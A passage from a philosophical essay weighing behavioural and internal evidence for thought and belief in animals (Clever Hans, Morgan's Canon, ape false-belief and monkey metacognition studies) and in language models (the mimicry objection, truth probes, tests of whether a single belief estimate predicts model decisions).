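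The reply succeeds against anyone who demands certainty from machines but not from people. It is less effective against someone who has a particular reason to think that a machine's words are misleading. The consistency argument about dogs has the same limitation, and so does a later version of the reply by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, which *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes with approval. Harnad says that after a lifetime of letters from a pen-pal, we could infer that the pen-pal had a mind without meeting them, so denying a mind to a machine that wrote the same letters would be arbitrary. But the reader of ordinary letters has good reason to believe that a human composed them. If the pen-pal turned out to have copied every letter from a manual, the reader would stop treating the letters as evidence of the pen-pal's opinions. Learning how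 words were produced can therefore change what they are evidence of, without raising doubt about other people.

### The mimicry objection

Language models now do much of what Descartes thought no machine could do. Freire and colleagues describe them as among the first artefacts able to produce long, new and appropriate text on many subjects. Anyone who accepts Descartes's test as a proof of thought should conclude that the models think. To reject that conclusion, one has to explain why appropriate language is good evidence of thought in people but not in these machines.

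The usual explanation is that the models learned from human writing. The mimicry objection can be put like this:

1. A person's words are good evidence of a thought when people who had the thought would be much more likely to say those words than people who did not.
2. Developers train a language model to continue text that people wrote, and people often wrote those words because they had the thought.
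3. The model may therefore produce the same words whether or not it has the thought.
4. To the extent that it would, its words are weaker evidence of the thought than a person's would be.

The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

Pr(words | thought) ÷ Pr(words | no thought)

Suppose a woman comes out of the maze and says she had half expected a dead end. Suppose also, for illustration, that people who had expected one say so 50% of the time, and people who had not expected one say so 1% of the time. Her remark is then 50 times as likely if she expected a dead end as if she didn't, so a listener who started at a 50% probability that she expected one should move to about 98%. A model trained on many stories about mazes might make the same remark 50% of the time if it had the expectation and 40% of the time if it didn't. The remark is then only 1.25 times as likely if the model had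 the expectation, so the listener should move from 50% to about 56%.

The objection does not show that the model lacks such a thought. If the two percentages were equal, the model's words would leave the listener as uncertain as before. Descartes made the same objection about a magpie that said "good day" to its mistress. He explained the greeting by the treats the bird was given for saying it, not by any wish to greet her.

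People find it hard to discount words as evidence of thought. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in language that resembles the products of human thought, as people see faces in clouds. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding on very little evidence. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with language models. Freire and colleagues answer that a better performance might just strengthen the illusion, though they also say that some attributions of mental states to machines may be correct. A lasting impression is useful evidence of thought only if a system without thoughts would probably have failed to sustain it.

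### How a capacity arose and what it is

Some critics go further and argue that training on text rules out thought. Emily Bender and colleagues, who popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models in 2021, said that a model's text could not be based on any intention to communicate or any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. On this view, a model's words are not evidence of understanding, because of how it was trained.

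Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a description of the training does not reveal what the model learned from it. Predicting the next word involves many different tasks. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model might rely on having seen the sentence before or draw the conclusion from the premises. The training rewards either method, but only the second is likely to work reliably on an unfamiliar argument with the same form. Developers also commonly train models on people's judgements of their answers, and a model might do well at this partly by learning to represent what its readers want. Whether it has done so is a factual question about the model.

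Turing answered the claim that machines never originate anything by asking who could be sure that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". A girl may start by chanting her multiplication tables without understanding them and later work out sums that nobody taught her. Her teacher would not deny that she can multiply just because she started by imitating others.

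The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an example in which history seems to matter. An ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to draw him, so Putnam denied that the line by itself represents him. If a thought is about Churchill only because of some suitable connection with him, a system's past may help determine whether it can think about him. A language model's connection with Churchill is not an accident like the ant's, because the model learned his name from the writing of people who had met him or read about him. Philosophers disagree about whether such an indirect connection is enough. Most people who think about Churchill today also know of him only through what others have said, written or filmed, although they have seen and touched other human beings and the model has not.

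The history of a capacity does not settle what the capacity is, unless a particular history is part of what it means to have it. The history still affects the evidence, because it determines which other explanations an investigator should take seriously. A dog that barks up an oak cannot be imitating something it has read, but imitation is always a possible explanation of what a language model writes. Investigators can test that explanation by looking for cases where imitation and the proposed capacity would lead to different answers.

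One method is to alter a familiar problem, much as the experimenter moved the wasp's cricket. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models still gave this answer in 2024 even when someone had changed the riddle so that the mother died. They had evidently matched the new riddle to the old one and repeated its answer. But people make similar mistakes. Many people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark say two, without noticing that the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Newman thinks Descartes's unmaskings, too, are best read as showing only that the particular performance did not come from reason.

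Other failures have little to do with reasoning. Language models were once notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". They receive text in chunks that may be several letters long, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so they had no direct access to the individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception.

Success on an altered problem is better evidence than failure if the problem is new enough, though it is hard to say how new it must be. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle is clearly too little, but an entirely unfamiliar task might defeat a person too. Grzankowski and colleagues add that crediting a model with a general capacity helps predict how it will do on further tasks, whereas "it only predicts the next word" is equally compatible with success and failure. A critic could more usefully propose that the model matches superficial patterns,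 in which case it should do worse when a problem's superficial details change. Experiments can decide case by case between this explanation and the claim that the model reasons.

The mimicry objection therefore weakens some kinds of linguistic evidence much more than others. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that it has force against a model's reports of conscious experience, because human writing is full of such reports and a model could reproduce them without experiencing anything. It has less force when the facts of a new situation determine which words are correct. If a model gives the right route through a newly drawn maze, and a different, correct route after someone moves a wall, it must somehow be using information about this maze, because old descriptions of mazes can't supply those turns. If the model then adds that it was relieved to find the exit, the stories it has read are enough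 to explain the remark.

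## Behavioural tests of thought in animals

Researchers can't question an animal, but they can change a task until two explanations of its behaviour predict different results. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst used this method to expose a famous mistake in the study of animal minds. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to add, work with fractions and tell the time. A committee of experts found no trickery in 1904, and Hans could answer strangers' questions when von Osten was away.

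Pfungst suspected that Hans was getting the answers from the questioner. When the questioner knew the answer, Hans could have tapped the right number either by calculating it or by picking it up from the questioner, so Pfungst set problems that nobody present could solve. Two men each whispered a number in the horse's ear for Hans to add, and neither heard the other's number. Hans nearly always failed these sums, but nearly always succeeded when somebody knew the total. He also did badly when he could not see the questioner.

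Pfungst then found the cue. Without realising it, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could start and stop Hans's tapping by deliberately making the same movements, without asking him anything.

None of this showed that Hans had no thoughts. He may have thought that he would get a carrot if he stopped when the questioner's head moved. Pfungst could rule out arithmetic because, when nobody knew the answer, Hans had the same problem to solve but no cue. It is much harder to tell whether an animal is thinking or just responding to a cue when it could have the thought only by noticing that cue.

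### Morgan's Canon

Many researchers guard against such mistakes with a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1892. Morgan's Canon says that nobody should explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's dog, for example, could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. According to the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident, and the escape eventually became a habit. A visitor might have thought instead that the dog understood latches.

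Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, notes that the 1892 version of Morgan's Canon applied only when the lower explanation was a fair one. Morgan used the rule against the naturalist George Romanes, who had credited dogs with a general idea of things that are good to eat. Morgan thought dogs only needed to recognise particular things as good to eat, which is still a mental act. Yet by 1938 Skinner was praising Morgan for dispensing with mental states in animals altogether. Curry compares the Canon to a Quaker gun, a log made to look like a cannon, and thinks Morgan wanted researchers to think twice before crediting an animal with a sophisticated thought, not to stop doing so.

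Even this milder rule needs a justification. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, separates two versions that researchers often confuse. When the evidence fits both a higher and a lower explanation, the conservative version requires researchers to accept the lower one, while the restraining version only requires them not to accept the higher one yet. Fitzpatrick objects that researchers who follow the conservative version draw a conclusion about an animal from evidence that doesn't favour it, when they could say that they don't know which explanation is right.

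Defenders often reply that lower explanations are simpler, but an explanation can be simple in several ways. Explaining an animal's behaviour by habit alone may require many assumptions about its past experience. It can also require more evolutionary changes than crediting the animal with human-like thought, according to Sober's argument about related species. Morgan himself did not rely on simplicity. He thought the simplest explanation of an animal's action was usually the one we would give for a person's, and he warned that simplicity was "no necessary criterion" of truth.

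Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think that Morgan had a better argument than philosophers have recognised, though their main aim is not to defend the Canon. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If so, an animal with the higher faculty should be able to do something useful that it could not do with the lower one alone. Researchers who look hard for such behaviour and don't find it have some reason to doubt that the animal has the higher faculty. Their reason is the failed search, not a rule about which explanation to prefer before anyone has looked.

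Working scientists may use the Canon more loosely than its critics suppose. The OECS describes a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues. Philosophers often take the Canon to favour learned associations over cognition, but the psychologists did not seem to read it that way. Morgan himself was willing to be impressed by animals. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary on the survey, describes how he marvelled at a digger wasp that used a pebble as a hammer.

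### Anthropectomy

Anthropomorphism, in the sense that worries scientists, means attributing a human trait to an animal without good evidence that the animal has it. In 2014, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss named the opposite mistake anthropectomy, from Greek words for "human" and "cutting out". It means denying that an animal has such a trait without good evidence that the animal lacks it.

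Ordinary statistical practice can easily lead researchers into anthropectomy, the mistake of denying animals human-like traits they actually have. Researchers usually start from a null hypothesis, for example that chimpanzees do not know what others can see, and reject it only if the results would be unlikely if it were true. Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not confirm it, because the experiment may have been too small or the task may have bored the animals. A researcher who then concludes that chimpanzees do not know what others can see is treating a lack of evidence for the ability as evidence against it.

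Some scientists think the null hypothesis should be that an animal lacks the trait being tested, because people readily see themselves in animals. That may be a sensible precaution with dogs, but people are much less inclined to credit fish with human traits. Where people already underestimate an animal, the precaution would make the error worse. Buckner's anthropofabulation is a related error that comes from exaggerating what people can do.

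### Where apes expect a mistaken man to search

For years, great apes failed tests of whether they understood that someone else had a false belief. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, used a method designed for human infants. Forty-one chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched short films while a camera tracked their eyes, without having to choose or learn anything.

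In the first experiment, a person in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man fetches a stick and strikes the haystack where Kong is hiding. After two films like this, each ape saw one of two test films:

- **The man sees the move.** Kong hides in one haystack and moves to the other while the man watches. The man goes indoors and Kong runs away. The man should expect Kong in the second haystack.
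- **The man misses the move.** Kong hides in one haystack and the man goes indoors. Kong moves to the other haystack and then runs away. The man should expect Kong in the first haystack.

The man then comes back and walks up the middle with his stick, and the test measures which haystack the ape looks at first. The ape knows that Kong has gone, so Kong's real position gives it no reason to look at either haystack. An ape that always looked at Kong's last hiding place would be right in one film and wrong in the other. To avoid a Clever Hans effect, the man wore a cap and looked at a marker midway between the haystacks. Twelve people who saw only his approach could not tell which side he would strike.

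Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man should have expected Kong. A second experiment used a stone hidden under one of two boxes, and 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct box. Krupenye and colleagues also repeated the first experiment with the same apes, switching which film each ape saw. This time 19 apes looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other. That difference could easily have been chance, though the two rounds together still favoured the correct haystack.

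The practice films raise a further doubt. In these films, the man knew where Kong or the stone was, so his actions should have been easier to predict. Yet in the first practice film about the stone, 13 apes looked first at the correct box and 13 at the wrong one, and in the second the split was 16 to 10. Krupenye and colleagues suggest that some apes needed the practice to understand the story. That is reasonable, but it means the apes had shown little sign of predicting the man's actions when he was right before they seemed to predict them when he was wrong.

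Even if the apes did predict the man's action, they may not have thought about his beliefs. In *Apes Submentalise* (2016), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes asked whether they were "submentalising", or using general processes such as attention and memory to produce behaviour that looked like an understanding of minds. In *Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues rejected this explanation. They and others had run a control in which moving shapes replaced the characters, and the apes did not show the same pattern. But the apes might still have relied on a behavioural rule that people search for things where they last saw them.

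Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, tried to exclude such rules. They gave 47 apes a few minutes with a cloth barrier that was opaque for some and see-through at close range for others. The two kinds looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a film in which a man goes behind such a barrier while Kong moves a stone and takes it away. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque should expect the man to search in the old place. Since every ape saw the same film, nothing the man did could explain a difference between the groups.

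The groups differed in how long they looked at each box, and only the apes with the opaque barrier looked significantly longer at the correct one. But the groups did not differ in where they looked first, the main measure in 2016.

| Test | First looks at the correct place | First looks at the other place | How often guessing would give a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 20 | 10 | 10% |
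| Haystacks, repeated with the same apes | 19 | 12 | 28% |
| Boxes | 17 | 5 | 2% |
| Boxes, apes that knew the barrier as opaque | 7 | 6 | 100% |

Kano and colleagues note that researchers had come to prefer looking time because it gave more consistent results. Still, counting success on either measure makes a chance success more likely. First looks were more often correct than incorrect in every test, but only the 2016 box experiment is convincing by itself.

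Apes have also taken an active part in a test of false belief. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues let apes help a person who was trying to open a box. The apes' help differed depending on whether the person had seen an object leave that box. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to hidden food more often, and sooner, when their human partner had not seen where it was. This is good evidence that the bonobos distinguished a partner who had seen where the food was from one who hadn't, but it does not show that they understood false belief.

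### Attempts to repeat the results in humans

The method's record with human children is another reason for caution. The ape films were modelled on a 2007 experiment by Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra, in which most of 20 two-year-olds seemed to anticipate where a mistaken woman would reach. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children with the original films. Southgate and Csibra took part in the new study.

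Kampis and colleagues had 90 children left after excluding those who were inattentive or looked at neither side. Only 49 correctly anticipated the woman's reach in the second practice film, when she knew where the ball was. Of those 49, 22 looked first at the correct place in the false-belief film, slightly fewer than guessing would produce. The researchers concluded that the films do not reliably lead two-year-olds to predict anything, so the films can't show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs.

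Other large studies have given mixed results. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, followed children from two to four years old and found that they predicted actions from goals more clearly than from false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* describes an easier test, run in many laboratories, about whether someone knew where an object was. The eye movements of 703 adults differed between the two cases, but those of 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted.

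These failures do not show that the ape results were wrong. The adults' results suggest that eye movements can reveal what people expect, and a film about a fight with King Kong may hold an ape's attention better than a puppet holds a child's. But most of the eye-tracking evidence from great apes comes from one group of collaborators who tested many of the same animals. A large study by other researchers who chose the measure in advance would be more useful than another variation on the experiment. There is some evidence that apes anticipate what a mistaken person will do, and weaker evidence that they do so by representing the person's belief.

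### Declining a hard question

People who are unsure of an answer may say so or skip the question. To find out whether animals can also monitor their own uncertainty, researchers have given them a way to skip. In a 1995 experiment by J. David Smith and colleagues, a dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let him escape to an easier trial. He used it mainly when a tone was only just below 2,100 hertz, where he was most likely to be wrong. People given a similar task did much the same and said they had felt unsure.

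The dolphin could have done this without thinking about himself. Suppose each paddle attracts him with a certain strength, and the escape paddle always has a strength of 0.6 (the figures are invented). A clearly low tone gives the "low" paddle a strength of 0.9 and the "high" paddle 0.1, so he presses "low". A tone near the boundary gives both of them 0.5, so he presses the escape paddle. His behaviour depends on how uncertain he is, but nothing in him represents the fact that he is uncertain.

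In 2001, Robert Hampton made this explanation harder to apply by testing memory. He showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and then removed it. After a delay, the monkeys could usually choose whether to take a test of which picture they had seen, but on some trials they had to take it. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining the test earned a pellet, which they liked less. They chose before the test pictures appeared, so they could not be reacting to how hard those pictures looked. Both monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test than when they had to take it, and they declined much more often when Hampton had not shown them a picture at the start.

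The monkeys must have been responding to something about their own memory. But a weak memory could make them decline directly, just as a faint smell might make a dog give up a trail. It would help to know whether the same ability appears in very different tasks. In 2007, Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had two monkeys bet on answers they had just given. A risky bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a safe bet always won one. If *p* is the chance of being right, the risky bet wins 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 tokens on average, which is more than the safe bet only when *p* is above two-thirds. The monkeys first learned to bet on judgements about what they could see, and when they moved to a memory task, they placed suitable bets almost at once.

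Their quick success suggests that the monkeys had a confidence signal that was not tied to particular pictures. Smith and colleagues provided further evidence by withholding feedback until a monkey had finished four trials, then giving the rewards and penalties out of order. This made it hard for the monkeys to learn which stimuli to avoid, but one of the two still declined the difficult ones.

Researchers disagree about what follows from these results. Jonathon Crystal and Allison Foote, who had tested rats in this way, invoked Morgan's Canon in 2009 and said that the burden of proof favoured the simpler account. Carruthers argued that first-order states could explain all the results, so people should not credit animals with thoughts about their own thoughts. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism", because Carruthers accepted a simpler explanation after showing only that it was possible.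 Carruthers also argued that such thoughts are demanding and probably rare in nature. That may be a good reason to doubt that fruit flies have them, but it is a poor reason to doubt that monkeys and apes do, since humans are their close relatives and certainly have them.

The evidence supports a position between these two. Some monkeys can use a general signal of how likely they are to be right, which is more than a reaction to particular stimuli. These experiments do not settle whether a monkey that uses the signal also judges that it is unsure.

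### The Asymmetric Dependency Problem

Povinelli thinks no experiment of the usual kind could settle such questions in an animal's favour. He reached this view after testing whether seven chimpanzees understood seeing. The chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people. When one person faced them and the other had turned away, they immediately begged from the one facing them. But when one wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth, they at first begged from both equally. They usually learned to tell such pairs apart within 4 to 20 trials. Povinelli concluded that they were responding to faces and postures, not to whether someone could see.

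After one of his lectures, a philosopher asked whether the experiments could have shown that chimpanzees understood seeing even if the animals had done everything right. Povinelli recalls that he "merely blinked". He and Jennifer Vonk later worked the objection into an argument, which he now calls the Asymmetric Dependency Problem:

1. Nobody can perceive another's seeing, so an animal could think that a person sees it only by noticing something perceptible, such as a face turned towards it.
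2. An animal with the higher-order thought must therefore also have a first-order representation of the perceptible sign. The reverse is not true.
3. In these experiments, the animal has to predict what somebody will do. It could go from the sign to the thought that the person sees it, and from there to the prediction. But it could also go directly from the sign to the prediction, if it has learned that people who face it hand over food.
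4. The first-order representation is therefore needed on either account, and is enough to explain success.
5. So success cannot show that the animal has the higher-order thought.

Better controls don't seem to help. Robert Lurz and colleagues (2018) had a person sit with their back to each chimpanzee. The chimpanzees begged more when the person's face was visible in a mirror than when a photograph of the face hung in the mirror's place. Lurz and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees understood that the person could see them in the mirror. Povinelli answers that a face in a mirror looks more like a real face than a photograph does. If the researchers removed every perceptible difference, even an animal that understood seeing could not tell the two situations apart. Pfungst did not face this problem, because a horse that could really add would not need to see the questioner's head.

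The argument applies to tools as well. In a 2009 experiment by Auguste von Bayern and colleagues, four New Caledonian crows learned to push down a small platform with their beaks to release a worm. When the researchers put the platform out of reach at the bottom of a tube, two of the crows dropped stones on it. Taylor considered two explanations:

- **First-order:** the crow knows that when something touches the platform, the platform collapses and the worm comes out.
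- **Higher-order:** the crow knows that the stone exerts a force, which makes the platform collapse.

To apply the idea of force here, a crow must first notice that the stone touches the platform. If it has also learned that contact makes the platform collapse, it already has a reason to drop the stone. Povinelli adds that the crows may have been trying only to touch the worm, not to collapse the platform. When they later had both sticks and stones, they always chose sticks.

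Povinelli doesn't think it matters that these crows had never solved the problem with stones before. When Michael Tomasello objected at a lecture that Povinelli's chimpanzees had never seen the transparent barriers used in one experiment, Povinelli answered that first-order representations are abstract too. A chimpanzee that has learned to rake in a red apple does not have to relearn the skill for a green one. An experiment must also resemble something the animal knows, or the animal could not make sense of it. No one has a principled way to make a task familiar enough for the animal to understand but too unfamiliar for its first-order knowledge to help.

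This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks success on a new task proves higher-order thought, but it does not show that the first-order explanation is true. The crows had used their beaks, so they had to treat a falling stone like a pushing beak. "Anything that touches the platform makes it collapse" covers both, but so does "anything that pushes hard enough". The two ideas make different predictions about a feather, or about a stone too light to move the platform. If a crow that had never dropped anything on a platform rejected the feather at its first opportunity, that would be some evidence for the second idea. Povinelli could say that the crow had classified the feather by how easy it was to lift, and researchers would then need another test to separate the effort of lifting an object from the force it exerts on the platform.

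### Whether tests can show only absence

Povinelli still thinks such experiments may be able to show the absence of higher-order thoughts, though not their presence. He and Vonk argued that some patterns of results could come from a mind with or without higher-order thoughts, while others would be expected only from a mind limited to first-order states. His example of the latter pattern is an animal's consistent failure to transfer what it has learned between tasks that look different but depend on the same idea, such as weight.

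The two claims are consistent if "show" means "prove", but not if it means "provide evidence". Suppose an animal with an idea of weight has a 10% chance of failing a set of weight tasks, and an animal without the idea has a 60% chance. Failure is then six times as likely without the idea, so it is evidence that the animal lacks it. But the chance of passing is 90% with the idea and 40% without it, so passing is 2.25 times as likely with the idea and is evidence that the animal has it. Other figures would change the strength of the evidence, but if failing a test makes it less likely that an animal has an idea, passing must make it more likely.

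Povinelli could reply that he was asking for unique evidence, which only higher-order thought could explain. Success on a test doesn't provide that, but failure isn't unique evidence of absence either, since an animal with the idea might not have applied it, as the students with the harmless trap showed. If the standard is good evidence instead, success and failure both count, and how much they count depends on how likely each result would be with and without higher-order thought.

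A pattern across many tasks can favour one account over another. Povinelli tests a study by removing the higher-order states from its explanation and asking whether the first-order states are enough to explain the result. Once the result is known, they nearly always are. But he also says that first-order minds find some relations much harder to learn than others, which is how he explains his chimpanzees' failures at sorting by weight. A first-order account therefore predicts failure on some tasks. If animals kept succeeding at those tasks, its supporters would have to keep adding first-order knowledge to the account, which would become less credible each time.

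The psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested testing whether a single inner state connects what an animal observes to how it responds. Suppose a chimpanzee responds in three different ways to each of four signs that another animal has seen some food. It might have learned twelve separate connections between signs and responses. Or all four signs might lead to a single inner state that leads to the three responses, which would require only seven connections. If the chimpanzee learned a fifth sign in one situation and immediately responded to it appropriately in the others, the single state would be the better explanation. Povinelli can fairly answer that this state might represent a pattern of behaviour rather than seeing. But he would then be accepting that the experiments can reveal how an animal's mind is organised, and disputing only what the state represents.

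The philosopher Marta Halina argued in 2015 that the problem is an ordinary one in science. Scientists always face rival hypotheses about things they can't observe, and they choose between them by testing what each predicts. She also described Povinelli's view as a kind of behaviourism in which animals explain one another's behaviour without reference to minds. Povinelli rejects the comparison because behaviourists avoid mental states, whereas he attributes many to chimpanzees. He is right that the label doesn't fit, but his reply doesn't answer her main point about testing rival hypotheses.

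The argument could also be used to deny that people have higher-order thought. The 703 adults who watched the films about knowledge and ignorance could have predicted the actor's behaviour from what had been in front of her eyes. The explanation would still be sufficient without any mention of her knowledge. Stemmer had used similar reasoning to argue that brain states leave nothing for mental states to explain. Povinelli accepts that people often manage without higher-order thoughts, but he considers it obvious that they have them.

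He can point to what people say, which is not part of the experiments he criticises. People tell one another what a third person wrongly believes, and argue about gravity and ghosts. Someone determined to avoid higher-order states could still say that a speaker has merely learned which perceptible situations call for the words "she doesn't know". Hardly anyone believes this, because people use those words sensibly in countless new situations, and having the idea of not knowing explains this much better than a huge collection of learned connections would. If this kind of inference to the best explanation is a good way to reason about people, it is also a good way to reason about apes, though researchers have so far found far less in apes to explain.

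## Whether language models have beliefs

In some ways a language model is easier to study than an ape. Researchers can ask it thousands of questions, reset it after each one and record every number it computes. But unlike an ape, a model doesn't share ancestors or a brain structure with people, so evidence that it has beliefs has to come from its behavior and internal computations.

### How a model produces an answer

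Suppose someone types "The exit is on the left, so at the fork she turned". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how a model continues a text like this:

1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The model converts each token into a list of numbers. At first, the list for "left" is the same in every text.
3. The numbers pass through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers using those of other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" can take in information about the class.
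4. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.
5. The program picks a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

These calculations depend on stored numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model. They first adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, then train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. The weights normally stay fixed after that, but the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, are different for each text.

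These steps can all be described without mentioning beliefs. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from how a model was trained that it only predicts tokens and can't reason. The same reasoning would imply that animals can only reproduce, because natural selection shaped them to leave descendants.

### What would make the attribution true

A model's statement that the exit is on the left does not show that it believes this, because the same model will write the opposite if asked for a story about a liar. As with the walker in the maze, a dispositionalist would examine how the model answers and chooses in many other situations, a follower of Dennett would test whether attributing the belief to it predicts its behavior, and a representationalist would look inside it for a representation of the exit's location.

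It is also unclear what would have the belief. The model's weights might hold standing beliefs, much as a person can have an opinion of plaid ties while thinking about something else. A passing judgement would more likely belong to an instance, which is the model together with the text it is processing in one conversation.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposed four conditions for a model's inner state to count as something like a belief. It should be accurate on subjects the model knows about. It should be coherent, so that if it marks a statement as true, it marks the statement's denial as false. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its answers.

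Researchers have some evidence of such states. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave models simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in. They found a pattern in the activations that separated true statements from false ones, and they could make a model treat a false statement as true by altering its activations along this pattern. This is evidence that the model uses the pattern, which a decoder alone can't provide. Millière and Buckner describe a similar experiment on grammar, in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

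Coherence has been harder to establish. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier methods for reading truth from activations and found that some failed on statements containing "not". The methods may have detected something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people write a sentence, or the models may have represented truth in a way that the methods missed.

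### Predicting a model's decisions from one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran something close to the test that Dennett's account calls for, checking whether a single number inferred from some of a model's answers could predict its other answers. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, such as a 70-year-old man without high blood pressure or diabetes, but wasn't told whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The rest described social science experiments without giving the results.

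For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions. Three were about how likely something was, and one of these asked for a probability. The other 13 called for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One left the decision entirely to the model. The other 12 used three equivalent ways of describing when to act. For example:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
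- Assume that missing a case is four times as costly as an unnecessary screening.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

If *p* is the probability of disease, the average gain from the bet is 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points, which is positive when *p* is above one-fifth. Someone who thinks disease is 30% likely and cares only about the average result should therefore act in all three cases.

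Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had a hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, for how strongly the model believed that the patient was ill or the player was a werewolf. They related it to each decision by the formula:

log-odds of acting = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The values of *a* and *b* could differ between questions, but *b* had to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made the model more likely to act. Without some restriction like this, a single number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would mean little.

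After fitting the formula to some cases, they tested it on new ones. They estimated *z* from the model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered pairs of cases with different answers 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

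The formula also predicted the strongest models' decisions well in conditions it had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted it using two subjects and two ways of describing the decision, then tested it on the remaining subject and description. If the formula had captured only a habit tied to medical wording, it would not have predicted decisions about a party game.

In the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. So in tasks like these, the probability a strong model states is usually a good guide to what it will do.

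Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything. They take no position on whether belief requires a particular kind of inner state, and they warn that models may form and use such states quite differently from people. They tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions.

The sceptic has a case, because a spreadsheet could make perfectly consistent decisions about screening by calculating each patient's risk from age and blood pressure and comparing it with a threshold. Few people would say that the spreadsheet believed the patient was ill. Dennett could answer that the spreadsheet is like a thermostat, which has beliefs only in a very minimal sense, whereas a model shows the same consistency about werewolves and experiments after reading ordinary prose. A representationalist may still suspect that the model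 has no stored belief about the patient. The models were instructed to reason before answering, so they may have worked out the probability afresh each time and reached similar results from the same facts. But representationalists already accept that people have implicit beliefs of much the same kind.

HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?*, an article about the philosopher Simon Goldstein's work, lists coherence and the ability to change one's opinion among the features of belief that AI lacks. The strongest models now look coherent on Smolin and Wilder's tests. Models usually stop learning once they are in use and forget earlier conversations, but an instance of a model can change its estimate as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several separate times and estimate the probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation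 in the estimates depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Forgetting does not rule out belief in an instance, since a person who couldn't form new long-term memories would still have beliefs during a conversation.

### Tracking what somebody else believes

Unlike an ape, a language model can take a false-belief test as a written story. For example, a man puts his keys in a drawer, his sister moves them while he is out, and the model has to say where he will look. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models often do as well as people or better on such stories, but have failed when researchers made simple changes to the stories.

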